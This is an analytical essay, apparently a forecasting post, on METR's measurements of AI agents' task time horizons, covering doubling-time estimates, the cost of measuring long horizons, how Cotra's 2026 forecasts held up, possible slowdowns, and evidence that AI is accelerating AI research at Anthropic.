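Starting the trend in an early year gives more data but mixes today's agents with models like GPT-2 that could barely be tested, while a later start describes the current pace but leaves few models. TH1.1 covers only 11 models that were the best available when they came out. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no interval for the doubling time since 2024. People who choose 2024 because the line seems to bend there will also tend to overestimate the speed-up, since some stretches of any noisy record look steep by chance. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that test did not cover the choice of starting year.

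For a one-year forecast, the recent pace is the better guide, because METR found doubling times of roughly three to four months on three suites. The right pace for a 2030 forecast is less clear. Naam notes that influential forecasts expect that as soon as next year, agents will do work that takes people years. To reach two working years by the end of 2027, horizons would have to double about every two months, which is at the fastest end of METR's interval.

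### Why longer horizons are hard to measure

METR's suite can't track the trend beyond 200 hours, because measuring a horizon requires tasks that are longer than the horizon and that the agent often fails. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, an agent with a 200-hour horizon would succeed on 84% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in TH1.1, and an agent with a 400-hour horizon would succeed on 90%. In a set of 20 such tasks, the two agents would differ by about one success, a gap that chance could easily hide. The 200-hour agent's success rate would fall to 23% only on tasks that take a person 800 hours, or 20 working weeks.

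Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would easily cost more than a million dollars. With tasks of 200 hours, the same plan would take 20,000 hours, about ten working years, and cost more than $6 million at the same rate. The suite could also be out of date before it was ready, because if it took six months to build, horizons would more than triple in that time at the current pace.

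METR will therefore probably have to estimate how long humans take on most of the tasks used to measure a 200-hour horizon. If so, the date when agents are measured as reaching that horizon will depend on those estimates as well as on the agents.

### How Cotra's forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. If the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year continued, the horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours. She set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

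In March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she called it "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to Cotra's January median forecast and about a quarter of her March guess. Another six weeks of growth at METR's pace would raise it to only about 35 hours. But Cotra's forecasts were for tasks like those in TH1.1, while the 27-hour figure comes from TH2, which has new and harder tasks.

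We can roughly convert TH2 horizons to the older suite, TH1.1, by assuming that horizons on TH2 doubled every 3.6 months from February to September 2026. The best model in February would then have had a horizon of about 7 hours on TH2, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1. By that ratio, 27 hours on TH2 corresponds to about 46 hours on TH1.1, which is above the top of Cotra's January range but less than half of her March guess. The conversion is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Her January forecast was therefore either very accurate or somewhat too low, and her March forecast was probably too high.

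The March forecast was an ordinary extrapolation from an unusually high starting point. A horizon of 12 hours in February would grow in ten months to 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, or to about 130 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Starting from the fitted trend instead of the latest model's horizon would have made the forecast less sensitive to one noisy result.

### What could slow the trend

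Companies can't multiply their spending on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) forever. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year, a $1 billion run would become an $81 billion run in four years. Once budgets grow more slowly, more of the improvement has to come from better methods, and companies also need compute to test those. Slower spending growth could lengthen the doubling time well before it stopped task horizons from growing.

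Reinforcement learning also takes more computing time when tasks are long. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, one attempt at a 200-hour task takes it 40 hours. In that time, it could make 200 attempts at one-hour tasks, each with its own score. A single score at the end of a long attempt also reveals little about which of its thousands of steps were mistakes. Companies can score the work in stages, but only if someone can tell whether each stage went well.

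Part of the speedup from reinforcement learning may be temporary too. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% increases the amount fiftyfold without a larger budget. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth requires more total compute. If this one-time increase caused much of the faster growth since 2024, horizons could return to doubling about every seven months.

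Large increases in training don't always produce jumps in horizons. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then. Companies had greatly scaled it up, and several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's, but GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump.

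None of these limits had clearly slowed METR's trend by November 2026, so they give more reason to doubt forecasts for 2029 than for next summer.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Growth could accelerate if AI helps companies build better AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

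METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. The published part of METR's argument relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

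Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. But its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is more informative.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most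 informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The horizons of public models don't show a doubling in the pace of capability growth. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with general capability, so doubling that pace should halve the horizon's doubling time. METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2024 were 89 days on one suite and 109 on another, and halving them gives 1.5 to 1.8 months. METR's November interval for the doubling time starts at 2.1 months. A 1.4-fold speed-up would give 2.1 to 2.6 months, which is consistent with that interval.

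Unreleased models may explain the difference. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. If the best internal models are pulling ahead of the public ones, METR's chart will show the acceleration late.

Whether faster research makes the horizon grow ever faster depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose each doubling makes research 10% faster. If the next doubling requires 5% more research, it takes about 95% as long as the last, and growth is faster than exponential. If it requires 15% more, it takes about 5% longer, and growth is slower than exponential even though AI is speeding up research.

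Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models add research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to more capable models. He thinks METR's findings strongly suggest that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. A roughly twofold speed-up without faster compute growth also contradicts economists' strongest claims that extra labour achieves little without extra compute. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that some methods may work only in much larger training runs. He therefore only moderately changed his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after full automation.

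Forecasts of automation still differ by years. METR's *Notes* lists a February 2026 model by Kwa, made before METR's assessment, that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads to near-full automation by the end of 2027. That measure allows human supervision, so even a share near 100% wouldn't mean that people were no longer involved.

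### From long horizons to general autonomy

Horizons might reach months without agents becoming generally autonomous. The best argument against this is that nobody can do months of work by following instructions alone. A person who spends six months on a project has to plan it, notice dead ends, remember what went wrong early on and decide which problems are worth fixing. An agent that completed such projects half the time would presumably have these skills too.

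This is plausible for most six-month projects, but METR doesn't draw its tasks at random from those projects. The longest tasks that are easy to score tend to have unusually complete specifications. Cotra lists examples that agents had already completed, though not perfectly, by March 2026, including a web browser, a C compiler (which translates C code into processor instructions) and a port of a large game to a new platform. Each would take a person working alone weeks or months. She thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work, when METR's best measurement on its own tasks was about 12 hours.

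An agent that copies an existing game may have to solve thousands of difficult programming problems, but it doesn't have to decide what the game should do, because it can compare its version with the original. If a task suite included ever longer projects of this kind, agents' horizons on it could grow from weeks to years, but the suite still wouldn't test whether agents can choose a goal or judge an uncertain result.

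A task with a checkable result can still require open-ended skills if its specification doesn't say how to reach that result. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, for example, the models had to decide what to try, and they fell far short of the human result. How much a task leaves undecided therefore matters more than how long it is. A horizon of several months on problems like this would be strong evidence of judgement in technical research, but it would tell us little about the ability to negotiate or manage people.

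Cotra raises a different difficulty. Very long tasks may mostly be collections of shorter ones. People can't usefully divide the work of fixing one bug, but they can split up a month of software work, and they nearly always split up a year of it. If tasks could be divided perfectly, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others completing it and keeping records.

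That would support the broad reading in software, because agents could take on year-long projects long before METR measured a one-year horizon. But horizons beyond 80 hours would then measure little new. METR excludes work that people can trivially split, so it might struggle to find a year-long task. Cotra's possible example is a mathematician who spends a year on a hard conjecture before the breakthrough.

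Cotra doubts that dividing a project into pieces would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. That planning is the open-ended part of the job. A program can test each finished piece, but flaws in the plan may not appear until the pieces are combined. Agents could partly compensate, since they are cheaper and more patient than people and can keep far more detailed records.

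The implications of a 200-hour horizon in July 2027 would therefore depend heavily on the tasks used to measure it. If they were mostly ports and rewrites of existing programs, companies could expect agents to complete many large, well-specified software projects, with people still deciding what to build. If they included research problems with a measurable result and no known method, agents might be able to run substantial parts of a technical research programme. Even then, an agent left alone on a project that would take a person five weeks would have an even chance of failing. With the usual gap between success thresholds, its 80% horizon would be only about 33 to 50 hours.
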